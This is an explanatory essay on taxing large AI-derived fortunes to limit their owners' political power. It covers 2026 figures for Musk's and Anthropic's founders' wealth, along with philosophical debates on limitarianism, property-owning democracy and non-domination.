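# Wealth taxation as a check on the political power of AI fortunes

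## Wealth taxes, AI fortunes and the argument about power

A wealth tax is a tax on the value of what a person owns, minus debts. Governments have mostly justified such taxes as a way to raise money or to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The debate over artificial intelligence has drawn attention to a different justification, that very large fortunes give their owners political power over everyone else, so a democracy should tax them mainly to limit that power and only secondarily for the revenue. This reasoning is much older than AI, but AI has created a group of enormous new fortunes, several of them held by people who also run the companies building the technology. At least one of those people has argued for taxing fortunes like his own.

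### How a wealth tax works

A wealth tax falls on net worth, which is the market value of shares, businesses, land, houses, cash and art, minus mortgages and other debts. Most proposals set a threshold and a marginal rate that applies only to wealth above it. A steep American example is the "Five and Dime" tax, which Hanauer, Volsky and Ritz disagree about at length in *Should Billionaires Exist?* The tax would take 5% a year of wealth between $50 million and $250 million, and 10% of wealth above that. A household worth $300 million would owe nothing on the first $50 million, $10 million on the next $200 million and $5 million on the last $50 million, for a total of $15 million, or 5% of its wealth. A household worth $20 billion would owe almost $2 billion a year.

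Some wealth taxes are collected only once, such as California's Proposition 40, a 5% levy on billionaires that was on the ballot in November 2026. A one-time tax does much less to shrink fortunes than an annual one. A fortune growing at 7% a year recovers from a single 5% levy in about nine months, whereas an annual levy counteracts that growth every year.

Other taxes on the rich apply only when someone receives income, sells an asset or dies. An income tax falls on what a person receives during a year, such as wages, interest and dividends, so a founder whose shares double in value owes no income tax on the increase. A capital gains tax falls on the profit from a sale. In Ritz's example, someone who buys a painting for $2 million and sells it for $5 million owes tax on the $3 million gain, whereas a wealth tax would apply to the painting's full value every year, even if the owner never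 sold it. An estate or inheritance tax applies after a death, and in the United States it exempts roughly the first $14 million.

The stock market listing of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, shows how much capital gains taxes can miss. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for some $280 million, and kept between 237 million and 241 million shares. A capital gains tax reaches the shares they sold, which were under 2% of their holdings, while a wealth tax would also reach the shares they kept.

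The tax would also require valuing these assets. Ritz objects that a fair annual valuation is hard to set because even listed shares can swing wildly within hours, and events in the autumn of 2026 supported his objection.

### How large the fortunes are

Here, an AI fortune means personal wealth held mainly as shares in companies that build AI systems or supply the computing they need. Elon Musk has the largest fortune that might count as one, though it fits the definition only loosely, since SpaceX launches rockets as well as developing AI and Tesla mostly sells cars. Musk became the first trillionaire on the day SpaceX went public in June 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Fourteen to One*) and held the title for less than two weeks (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). *Elon Musk loses his trillionaire crown as SpaceX and Tesla shares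 slide* (Young, 2026) put him at $957 billion on 25 June. By October he was a trillionaire again, for three days, before he lost $63 billion and fell back below $1 trillion (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*). On 1 December he had $890.4 billion, according to *Forbes* magazine's running ranking of billionaires (Kommersant, 2026, *Forbes*). Jeff Bezos came second with $377.4 billion, and Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg each had between $215 billion and $244 billion.

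Musk's fortune has fallen about 11% since it first reached a trillion dollars. That loss exceeds the combined holdings of five Anthropic founders at $20 billion each, and it roughly matches what one year of the Five and Dime tax would have taken from him. His political influence probably did not fall by a tenth over the same months.

The Anthropic fortunes are smaller, newer and even less steady. The company sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The shares first fell below that price on 24 November, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of reporting by CNBC and others, gives a low of $73.85 that week and a record close of $106.45 on 30 November. At those prices, the stake of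 a founder with 239 million shares, the middle of the range, would be worth the following amounts.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of one founder's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $19.8 billion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $23.2 billion |
| 20 November, afternoon | about $85 | $20.3 billion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $17.7 billion |
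| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $25.4 billion |

A tax assessor who picked the last date would have taxed each founder on over 40% more wealth than one who picked the low a few days earlier. All of these figures, Musk's included, predate the latest drop on 4 December, when the Nasdaq index fell 2.37% to 24,186.78 and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

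The new wealth extends well beyond the founders. Fore (2026) reports in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* that, at the offer price, the average Anthropic employee outside the founding group held more than $44 million, and 598 of them held at least $100 million. The average employee would fall just short of the Five and Dime threshold. Fore put the combined stakes of staff and founders at $433 billion at the first close, and closer to $350 billion after the price fell to about $88. (The fall in price alone would give about $390 billion, so the two totals probably rest on different counts.) Individuals do not own most of the company. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued it at $1.2 trillion, of which Amazon and Google together held $316 billion, more than twice the founders' share. A tax on personal wealth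 reaches such corporate stakes only by taxing the people who own Amazon and Google.

The usual measure of how wealth is distributed nationally is the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly estimate of which households own what. Herbst reports that the top 1% of American households held 32.5% of the nation's wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989, compared with 2.3% for the bottom half. The top share was 22.8% in 1989 and 30.9% at the end of 2024. Most of the rise came before the last eighteen months, but the share has since grown faster, by about one percentage point a year compared with less than a quarter of a point before. Eighteen months of rising share prices is a short period from which to infer a trend, and the figures stop in June, before the Anthropic listing and the autumn fall. The top 1% is also a much larger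 group than the one at issue, with well over a million households averaging about $45 million each, roughly the wealth of that average Anthropic employee.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for taxing AI fortunes as a check on power runs like this:

1. Great wealth gives its owner far more influence over public decisions than other citizens have.
2. AI is concentrating wealth in larger fortunes than before.
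3. Influence that unequal wrongs the citizens who lack it.
4. Taxing the largest fortunes would reduce their owners' influence.

If all four premises hold, a democracy has a reason to tax the largest fortunes that does not depend on how much revenue the tax raises. Someone could accept all four and still oppose the tax because it would reduce investment or charitable giving too much, or because another measure would achieve the same end with fewer drawbacks.

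Many popular arguments conflate premises 1 and 4. The very rich have influence, but it does not follow that they would have less of it if they were somewhat less rich. Hanauer and Volsky note that Musk gave more than $250 million to Donald Trump and other Republicans. That is about three hundredths of one percent of his fortune on 1 December. If a tax took half of everything he owns, he could still easily give the same amount every year for the rest of his life. Ritz argues that a person worth $50 million can still make massive campaign contributions, so even taxing away all wealth above that level would leave politicians with much the same incentives. Such a tax would clearly prevent purchases that take tens of billions of dollars, such as Musk's purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion in 2022. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for purchases on that scale than for campaign contributions.

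Premise 3 has two versions, which require different evidence. The first appeals to political equality, the ideal that citizens have equal opportunity to influence public decisions whatever their wealth. This version requires evidence that money actually gives the rich a greater say. The second appeals to non-domination, meaning freedom from anyone's uncontrolled capacity to interfere, even if that capacity is never used. On this version, a billionaire who stays out of politics is still a problem, because citizens depend on that restraint lasting. This makes the argument easier to establish but its demand harder to satisfy, since the owner's good behaviour is not enough.

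Only premise 2 is about AI. If it were false, because competition eliminated the profits or share prices collapsed, the other premises would still apply to any remaining great fortunes, and the argument would revert to the general one about wealth and democracy.

### How wealth turns into power

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's account of how money influences politics is the usual starting point. He distinguishes between money spent on candidates and legislators, money spent on shaping opinion, and the power owners have because governments need their investment. AI fortunes give reason to add a fourth route, control of the companies themselves.

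Political spending is the easiest channel of influence to measure. A hundred very rich families spent more than $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections, about a sixth of the total, according to Hanauer and Volsky. They also report a 160-fold rise in billionaires' political spending since 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Both are advocates, and one runs the campaign behind the Five and Dime tax. Their evidence that donors were rewarded is weaker than their evidence on spending. They point out that while Musk was working in Trump's administration, federal agencies dropped actions that had exposed his companies to $2.3 billion in potential liabilities. This is suggestive, but it does not establish that the donations were the cause,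 since a president who liked Musk for other reasons might have done the same.

Shaping opinion works more slowly. The very rich own media outlets and fund think tanks, so they help decide which proposals sound reasonable before politicians vote on them. An owner of a widely used AI model may also be able to shape opinion through how the model answers political questions.

Structural power is influence that owners have without any political spending, because governments anticipate where they will invest or move. Hanauer and Volsky use the term more broadly, to include media ownership, lobbying and government contracts, but the narrow sense identifies influence that campaign finance law cannot limit. One sign of it in the AI boom is how much banks now depend on the sector. Herbst quotes the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, which put the largest American banks' exposure to large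 technology companies, data center developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion. A government whose banks are this exposed has to consider AI companies' share prices even if nobody lobbies it. But much of this power belongs to the companies and the capital, whoever holds the shares, so moving stock from a founder to a pension fund might leave it largely intact.

The remaining channel is control of companies. Whoever directs a leading AI developer decides what it builds, who may use it and how much it spends on safety. These choices affect the public, but voters do not make them. This power can be out of proportion to wealth. Anthropic's founders, for example, own a minority of its equity but hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

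### Who has made the argument about AI

The most quoted statement comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology," in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. Amodei's argument about power was that AI would create "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and give the few who held them outsize political influence, as Fortune (2026) summarized it. He feared a concentration of wealth "that will break society." He and his co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also offered other billionaires what he called a pragmatic argument for supporting higher taxes on AI wealth, which was that if they refused to back a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob," as quoted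 in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

The two arguments are slightly in tension. If wealth already controlled politics, the mob would never get its tax passed and billionaires would have no reason to fear it. Amodei's appeal makes sense only if the rich have a great deal of influence but can still lose political fights.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised the same concern in a 13-page blueprint in April 2026, warning of "power and wealth becoming more concentrated instead of more widely shared." But its case for new taxes is mainly about revenue, and how to pay for public services if AI does more of the work and wages make up less of the economy. The taxes it suggested fall on corporate income, capital gains and automated labor, and Angelo (2026) describes their purpose as shifting the tax burden from labor to capital. The blueprint also proposed a public wealth fund to give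 citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which is closer to the question of power because it concerns who owns the companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the ideas as a way to share prosperity and build resilient institutions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren took up the executives' warnings a month later. Her office's *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's line about breaking society and concludes that "it's time to tax AI and invest in people." She called for new taxes on wealth and on data centers so that Americans share in AI's gains, emphasizing distribution and what the money could pay for. Senator Bernie Sanders puts power first. By May 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had spent more than a year on a national tour called "Fighting Oligarchy." Oligarchy means rule by a wealthy few, so their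 complaint is about who governs and would apply even if the federal budget were in surplus.

An objection to wealth taxes as a source of revenue doesn't necessarily answer the argument that they would limit political power. Bezos told CNBC that doubling his taxes would not help "that teacher in Queens." He may be right, but his remark addresses only the revenue argument. Musk's proposed "universal HIGH INCOME" checks from the federal government also leave the power argument unanswered, as does the "universal basic compute" favored by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which would give everyone access to AI's productive power. Both proposals might make people much better off without changing who owns the AI companies.

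The revenue and power arguments for a wealth tax conflict when the tax shrinks the fortunes it is levied on. Ritz objects that a wealth tax that reduced billionaires' wealth would erode its own base, so receipts would fall year after year. A finance ministry would see that as a defect, but someone worried about power would want the fortunes to shrink, and would consider a gentle tax a failure if it raised large sums forever while the fortunes kept growing. Hanauer and Volsky promise that the Five and Dime tax would both raise $6.8 trillion over ten years and end the concentration of wealth that turns economic success into political dominance. It could do some of each, but the more it reduces that concentration, the less revenue it can keep raising.

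### Four positions

People who take the worry about power seriously, or who think it overblown, have settled into roughly four camps.

- Limitarianism holds that no one should own more than some upper limit of wealth, and its supporters would use taxes to take what lies above it.
- Supporters of a property-owning democracy, an economy that keeps private property and markets but spreads ownership of capital widely, would give everyone a stake in AI companies.
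- Defenders of large fortunes would leave them alone, because they think the fortunes mostly reward and finance useful work and that a state strong enough to confiscate them is the greater danger.
- Others, Ritz among them, would regulate what money can do, through campaign finance and government ethics rules that stop the rich from turning wealth into influence.

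## The case for an upper limit on personal wealth

Limitarians argue that nobody should have great wealth because it gives people too much say over public decisions. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2023) gave the view its name and its best-known defense in *Having Too Much*, an essay first published in 2017. She does not claim that being rich is bad in itself, and she would have no objection to billionaires in a world without poverty or other urgent problems, where money could not buy influence. She also presents limitarianism as only part of a theory of justice, since people who agree on an upper limit can still disagree about how to distribute wealth below it.

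### The riches line

Robeyns starts with the poverty line, below which people lack the means for a decent life. She suggests there may also be a riches line, above which more money no longer helps a person flourish. She calls the money above that line surplus money. Flourishing here covers only the material side of life, such as health, housing, education, leisure and the ability to get around. The public would decide through democratic debate how much of each is enough, so a rich person who felt poor would still count as rich. For travel, she guesses that Europeans and North Americans would settle on a decent car or good public transport, but not a private jet.

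To compare a household with the line, she proposes a measure called the power of material resources:

(income + income in kind + annuity − work expenses − taxes − gifts) × household adjustment × personal adjustment

The annuity is the yearly sum the owner would receive for life in exchange for all the household's assets, including shares. The household adjustment accounts for the number of people living on the money, and the personal adjustment accounts for disabilities and other conditions that make the same standard of living cost more. Robeyns uses €200,000 a year as an illustrative limit. If annuities paid 4%, a single person with no income would reach it with €5 million in shares. Robeyns does not deduct campaign contributions, because the giver has used that money to decide which causes get funded.

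### Two reasons for a limit

Her argument from unmet urgent needs is that money that adds nothing to its owner's flourishing should go where it is needed more. Many people are destitute, homeless or without adequate mental health care, and governments need funds for shared problems such as climate change. This argument supports a limit on wealth as a way to raise revenue, and it would no longer apply if those needs disappeared.

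The democratic argument concerns power, and it has five steps.

1. In a democracy, nobody should have more political influence just because they are richer.
2. Money buys influence. Robeyns relies here on Christiano's account of the channels, which also covers the fundraising that decides who can run for office at all.
3. The rich can pay for influence at almost no cost to themselves. A poor person who gives $100 to a campaign may have to cut back on food, while someone above the riches line gives up nothing that affects their flourishing.
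4. Laws that separate money from politics cannot close enough of these channels.
5. A society that values political equality therefore has a reason to stop people from holding surplus money.

The third step explains why fortunes matter more than ordinary differences in income. Robeyns adds in *Why Limitarianism?* (2023), a later reply to critics, that scale makes the problem worse because the super-rich can spend massive amounts without any real sacrifice. Musk's $250 million in political donations fits her description well.

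The fourth step is more contestable. Robeyns considers campaign finance reform, public broadcasting and a proposal by Dean Machin that the super-rich should choose between a 100% tax on their excess wealth and the loss of some political rights. She thinks these would all leave the rich with too much influence, since they know officials and one another from schools and clubs, and someone without a vote can still fund a think tank. Her argument is plausible, but the point about social ties also counts against her own remedy, because a founder left with €10 million after the tax would still have his old friends in government. He would no longer be able to fund the think tank, though, and the friendships might matter less to the next generation.

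### The figures she proposes

Robeyns's original essay used a single wealth limit for both arguments and gave no firm figure. By her 2024 book, she had separated two limits, which *Review of Ingrid Robeyns' Limitarianism* (Damborenea and Brouwer, 2024) describes. The ethical limit, about €1 million per person in the Netherlands, is the most anyone can morally hold, and she would rely on conscience and social pressure to enforce it. The political limit is about 10 million euros, dollars or pounds per person, and she argues that governments should design taxes and other institutions so that nobody has more.

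Robeyns bases the ethical limit on survey research into how much wealth people think anyone can use to live well, but the reviewers describe her political limit as "merely an informative guess." In *Limitarianism*, Robeyns (2024) rejects the popular suggestion of setting the limit at a billion ("a billion is way too much") and makes the level depend on the society in question. A limit of $10 million would apply to far more people than the founders of AI companies. The average Anthropic employee, with more than $44 million at the offer price, would have over four times that amount.

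### Lost effort and lost donations

Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, answers two objections that Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Dumitru raised to the democratic argument. In their incentive objection, they assume that a limit means a 100% tax on income above the riches line. People at the line would then have little financial reason to produce more, and the government would collect less money for urgent needs than it would at a lower rate. Generous rich people would also have no surplus left to give to climate projects or groups that help build new democracies.

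Robeyns reports a consensus among public economists that a top income tax rate of about 70% raises the most revenue, and she accepts that a government concerned mainly with urgent needs should stop there. A government concerned only with political equality could go up to 100% if the higher rate produced more equality. Her position is consistent, but few people care only about political equality. For those who also value jobs, medicines and public services, the democratic argument supports a high rate but doesn't determine how high it should be.

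Timmer replies that Volacu and Dumitru have attacked one policy rather than the aim behind it. A policy can be limitarian in structure, by directly restricting how much anyone can have, or in aim, by shaping the economy so that extreme fortunes tend not to arise or last. His main example is an inheritance tax devised by the Italian writer Eugenio Rignano. It would lightly tax wealth that people made themselves and left to their heirs, then tax the same wealth more heavily each time it passed to another generation. Parents could still work to leave something to their children, but dynastic fortunes would shrink.

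Rignano's tax answers the worry about incentives, but it does little about AI fortunes. Musk and Anthropic's founders are alive and hold wealth they made themselves, which is the kind Rignano wanted to tax lightly. His tax might not take much of it until their grandchildren inherited. That is too late if the concern is who has power while societies decide how to govern AI. Taxing it more heavily sooner would bring back some of the incentive problem.

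Timmer also doubts that the rich do as much good as the objection assumes, and points out that people who are merely affluent could pool their donations. Volacu and Dumitru cannot consistently deny that such pooling is possible, because their other objection depends on it.

### Pooling money below the limit

The efficacy objection is that people under the limit could still combine to dominate politics. In a society where everyone has exactly €100,000, one person might spend her spare money on an expensive holiday while another joins a like-minded group and spends hers on lobbying. The lobbyists would end up with more influence even though nobody is richer than anyone else.

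Anthropic's staff would be a more worrying example. If a tax reduced the fortunes of the 598 employees with $100 million or more to $10 million each, they would still have almost $6 billion between them, and 1% of that would pay for a $60 million campaign. They would also share an obvious interest in how AI is regulated.

Timmer's answer is that limits are only a partial means to political equality and have to work alongside other measures. He gives four reasons to think they would still help:

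- Wealth attracts useful contacts and knowledge, and inheritance keeps these within the same families.
- People tend to judge their own success and influence too favorably, and the bias does most harm in those with power.
- With smaller fortunes, political spending would cost everyone a more similar sacrifice.
- People whose wealth is closer together have more similar interests, so a group that lobbied for itself would more often be lobbying for others too.

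The point about sacrifice is the most convincing, because it follows directly from the third step of the democratic argument. Pooling also has a drawback that Timmer does not mention. One billionaire can decide alone to spend $60 million, whereas 598 people have to agree, and some of them will disagree in public. A limit would therefore make political spending slower and more open to argument, even if the total stayed the same. The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that a limit would be enough by itself, but Robeyns and Timmer do not claim that.

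### Whether limits add anything to equality

Huseby (2023), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, makes the more basic objection that the democratic argument is about inequality rather than riches. If everyone were equally super-rich, they would all have surplus money, but nobody would have a political advantage. If a tenth of the population were equally super-rich and the rest had no surplus, the danger would come from the gap between the groups, and the super-rich would pose no such threat to one another. He concludes that inequality is the root of the problem and equality is the natural remedy.

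Huseby illustrates this with two people. Full flourishing takes 10 units, and A has 5 while B has 15. A limitarian objects only to B's extra 5 units and would be satisfied once they were gone, even if A still had 5. An egalitarian would give the 5 units to A, so that both had 10. Limitarians can support that transfer too, but Huseby thinks they would then be relying on egalitarianism or on sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough.

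Robeyns agrees that the threat to political equality comes from large inequalities, but she denies that this makes a limit redundant, because the egalitarian alternatives have their own problems. Equality of outcome would rule out higher pay for longer or more dangerous work. Equality of opportunity could permit fortunes of any size, as long as everyone had a fair chance of making one. A limit allows for differences in effort while preventing inequality from growing too large. Sufficientarians focus on what people should receive, and she thinks they need a separate account of who should pay.

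She also argues that starting from the bottom would do little for political equality, because poor people would spend the extra money on living better or could make only very small donations. American figures support her argument. Average wealth in the bottom half is roughly $64,000 per household, calculated from the Federal Reserve shares and the $45 million average for the top 1%. Musk's fortune on 1 December was about 14 million times that. Even if every household in the bottom half doubled its wealth, he would still have 7 million times as much as the average one.

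In *Presumptive Limitarianism*, Timmer (2023) sees an advantage in the overlap that Huseby criticizes. People can support an upper limit for their own reasons even if they disagree about whether justice is a matter of equality, need or priority for the worst off. Huseby still seems right about the theory, because a limit protects democracy only by narrowing a gap. But a legislature choosing a tax does not need a philosophically original principle. His point has practical consequences when the legislature chooses the level of the limit.

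### Why personal flourishing sets the wrong limit

If the gap in wealth does the damage, a riches line set at what one person needs to flourish is in the wrong place. Caranti and Alì (2021) make this objection most forcefully in *The Limits of Limitarianism*. People can buy influence before they have everything else they want, and the richer they are, the less they have to give up to do it, both below and above the line. Robeyns allows that people under the line might give up other things to fly to a party on the far side of the continent. They could equally give something up to fund a candidate, while a family that can barely pay the rent could not. Lowering the line would reduce this problem but do more harm to personal liberty and economic efficiency.

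In her introduction to the 2023 collection that reprints her essay, Robeyns accepts the central criticism and agrees that the democratic argument needs a relative threshold, one that depends on what other people have. The idea is old. In the *Laws*, Plato wanted nobody to own more than four times the poverty limit.

Caranti and Alì propose a modern version, in which nobody's income after taxes and benefits may exceed a fixed multiple of the average in the poorest part of the population. For the United States, they set the limit at 29 times the average of the poorest fifth. If that average were $20,000 a year, the ceiling would be $580,000, compared with a riches line of $200,000.

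| Situation | Average income of poorest fifth | Ceiling at 29 times | Income at the ceiling above the riches line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $20,000 | $580,000 | $380,000 |
| Only the rich gain | $20,000 | $580,000 | $380,000 |
| The poorest fifth gain 10% | $22,000 | $638,000 | $438,000 |
| Everyone's income doubles | $40,000 | $1,160,000 | $960,000 |

A limit tied to the incomes of the poorest rises when everyone grows richer, but not when only the rich do. This gives people at the limit a reason to want higher incomes at the bottom, since they can keep earning more as long as the poorest keep pace. Caranti and Alì think this design removes most of the incentive problem.

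Whether the limit *should* rise in proportion depends on what influence costs. Political advertising is partly a competition for attention, so if everyone has twice as much to spend, prices may double and nobody gains an advantage. On Robeyns's reasoning, however, the ceiling should rise more slowly than incomes, unless people's idea of a flourishing life becomes more expensive too. When all incomes double, the money that someone at the ceiling can spend without any sacrifice grows about two and a half times, from $380,000 to $960,000, while the poorest fifth still have none. Caranti and Alì suspect the opposite, that the difference in what influence costs rich and poor may shrink as both become better off, but they leave the mathematics to others.

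The number 29 also needs a justification. Caranti and Alì would choose the most permissive ratio that avoids what they call material domination, in which richer groups have a significantly bigger share of influence over a country's basic laws. Setting that ratio requires evidence on how influence grows with the gap in resources, and a judgment about how much extra influence is too much. Social scientists can supply the evidence, but the judgment is political, and the people making it would include those who already have extra influence.

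An income ceiling would also miss most of an AI fortune, just as an income tax does. Caranti and Alì therefore want a second ratio for wealth, or a single ratio that uses Robeyns's annuity to count assets as income. A wealth ratio is hard to construct because, if the poorest fifth own nothing after debts, any multiple of their wealth is also nothing. Robeyns's $10 million limit is roughly 157 times the average wealth of the bottom half of American households. Nobody has shown that a ratio of 100 would preserve political equality while 157 would not, or that 1,000 would be too high.

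### A cap, a steep tax or a presumption

The democratic argument does not support a hard cap at any particular figure. A cap makes most sense if something changes sharply at that figure, and on Caranti and Alì's account, which Robeyns largely accepts, influence increases gradually with wealth. The riches line did mark a sharp change, because money above it supposedly had no value to its owner. In *Limitarianism, Upper Limits, and Minimal Thresholds*, Timmer (2024) distinguishes that claim from a weaker one, that the owner does value the money but other concerns outweigh this. The weaker claim is more believable for AI founders. A founder's shares can give him a say in the company he built, which he may value more than anything he could buy by selling them. A tax would then take something that matters to him, so the gain to everyone else would have to be large enough to justify it.

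Robeyns no longer insists on a strict cap. In the lecture summary *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, Robeyns (2025) describes the limit as a "regulative ideal," worth pursuing even if no society ever fully reaches it. Damborenea and Brouwer quote her as writing that limitarianism does not necessarily require a top income tax rate of 100%. They find this surprising, since a definite threshold is the most distinctive part of her proposal, and they complain that she gives too little attention to the fiscal measures that would implement it.

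The argument does support a presumption against extreme wealth, which Timmer compares to the presumption of innocence. Officials often do not know who deserves what, or which theory of justice is correct. Until someone gives them good enough reasons to the contrary, he argues, they should act as if there were an upper limit, because wrongly assuming a limit does less harm than wrongly assuming there is none. They can be confident that billionaires are above the limit without knowing exactly where it lies. If the right limit were $10 billion, a thousand times Robeyns's $10 million, each of Anthropic's founders would have exceeded it even at the share price's November low.

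A steep tax on the largest fortunes fits this presumption better than a cap. Its rates can rise with wealth, as influence does, and a legislature can change them as evidence comes in. The case is much weaker for someone with $15 million, who is over Robeyns's limit but has far less political influence than a billionaire. The case also depends on the tax reducing influence, which the philosophers mostly assume. Defenders of large fortunes can try to rebut the presumption by showing that a particular fortune does more good in its owner's hands than elsewhere, or by arguing that owners have a right to what they earned, however much influence it brings.

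## The case for spreading ownership of AI capital

A limit on personal wealth determines how much one person may own, but not who should own the rest. Supporters of a property-owning democracy want ownership spread so widely that everyone gets part of their income from capital. They see taxing great fortunes as a step toward giving a share of capital to people who now own nothing.

### Meade, Rawls and the fair value of political liberty

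The British economist James Meade worked out the modern version in his 1964 book *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*. He imagined machines so productive that industry needed few workers. Wages would sink, most income would go to the few who owned the machines, and many of the others would end up as their servants. Unions could force wages back up, but this would cause unemployment. A welfare state could tax high incomes to support everyone else, but high rates would discourage work, and the same people would still own the machines. Meade preferred to spread ownership of property, because it gives people a security and bargaining strength that the same income in wages or benefits does not. He wanted, among other things, a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the recipient's wealth, which would give the rich a reason to leave money to people with little.

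The American philosopher John Rawls took the term from Meade. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that the purpose of inheritance taxes is to correct the distribution of wealth gradually and to "prevent concentrations of power detrimental to the fair value of political liberty," not to raise revenue. Political liberties have their fair value when people of similar talent and motivation have about the same chance of influencing policy or winning office, whatever their economic class. Rawls thought that giving everyone an equal vote was not enough to achieve this.

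In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls concluded that welfare-state capitalism fails this test. In a passage quoted in Liberal Currents' *The Liberal Democratic Socialism of John Rawls*, he wrote that its benefits may be generous, but it permits such unequal ownership of productive assets that control of the economy and much of politics "rests in few hands." He thought only property-owning democracy and liberal socialism could be just. Liberal socialism combines social ownership of firms with markets and free elections.

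Suppose two countries have identical incomes, and in each the poorer half receives $20,000 a year on top of wages. In the first, the government taxes a few owners and pays out the money as a benefit. In the second, the money is the return on capital that the recipients own. Rawls would prefer the second country, because in the first a small class still decides where to invest, and everyone else depends on the legislature renewing the payments. A supporter of welfare-state capitalism could be indifferent between the two.

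Later defenders have built on this. Martin O'Neill emphasizes that spreading capital ownership changes people's power and standing in economic life as well as in elections. Alan Thomas, in *Republic of Equals* (2017), argues that a class with a near-monopoly on capital will dominate everyone else, however well the state compensates them.

Critics reply that no property-owning democracy has ever existed. *Defining property-owning democracy* (2021) points out that philosophers define the system by the distribution it would produce more than by its policies, and that several of Meade's policies already exist in welfare states. The criticism is fair, and it suggests that the choice between the two systems is mostly one of degree. For example, an inheritance tax that exempts the first $14 million is a very weak version of what Meade had in mind.

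### Domination by someone who never interferes

Thomas draws on a republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) whose best-known modern theorist is Philip Pettit. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The slave is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time and the slave couldn't stop him. Free people, in Pettit's view, can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Pettit also requires that citizens control the state, which means they have an equal opportunity to influence it, though not equal success. Otherwise, whoever runs the government could withdraw the laws that protect citizens from each other.

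Icardi (2023), in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, applies this to wealth by imagining two people. Apolitico is very rich and uninterested in politics. Politico is much poorer but spends everything he has on politics, so he ends up with more influence. Icardi argues that Apolitico still dominates Politico because he could enter politics with overwhelming resources whenever he liked. Politico doesn't dominate Apolitico, because Apolitico had at least as good an opportunity for influence and declined it. Icardi would therefore limit Apolitico's fortune rather than Politico's spending, and would set the limit where institutions start to lose control of wealth rather than at Robeyns's riches line.

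For Pettit, though, the capacity has to be *uncontrolled*. Voters have some control over a rich man if they can change his taxes or restrict his spending, so the disagreement is about how much control they have.

John McCormick shares the worry about economic elites but believes people should be free to run businesses and accumulate different amounts of wealth. He thinks institutions could provide enough of a check on the rich, and he would create assemblies that exclude them, where other citizens can deliberate and decide among themselves. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), he proposed a modern tribunate of 51 citizens, chosen by lot, with the power to veto some acts of government.

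Icardi answers that formal barriers can't stop owners from moving their capital, or governments from anticipating that they will. Policing every use of money would also invade privacy. She borrows Christian Schemmel's comparison of limiting wealth to disarmament, which is safer than letting people keep their weapons and forbidding them to fire. McCormick's proposal seems at least as good as hers on campaign donations, since a tribunate could veto a law that donors had paid for, whether they were one billionaire or 598 employees pooling their money. But Icardi is right about investment, because no assembly can veto a decision not to build a data center.

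A cap on fortunes would not prevent that decision either, if a slightly less rich investor could make the same threat. Spreading ownership is more promising, because citizens who owned most of the capital would put their own jobs and public services at risk by moving it abroad. A fund manager looking for the best return might still move it.

### What changes if AI replaces labor

Workers have always had some power even when they own nothing, because owners need them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI would end this. Thomas Piketty had claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed people to operate them, so adding more machines made workers scarcer and raised their wages. They think he will be right once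 robots can do that work instead.

The disagreement turns on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap labor for capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard textbook model with fixed technology:

capital's share of income ÷ labor's share ∝ (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

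If capital starts with a third of national income, the share changes as follows when capital per worker grows.

| σ | Capital's share today | After capital grows tenfold | After capital grows a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 83% |

Accumulation by the rich limits itself when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 1, because returns fall faster than capital grows, and reinforces itself when σ is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labor in the United States, but they claim that full automation would push σ above 1.

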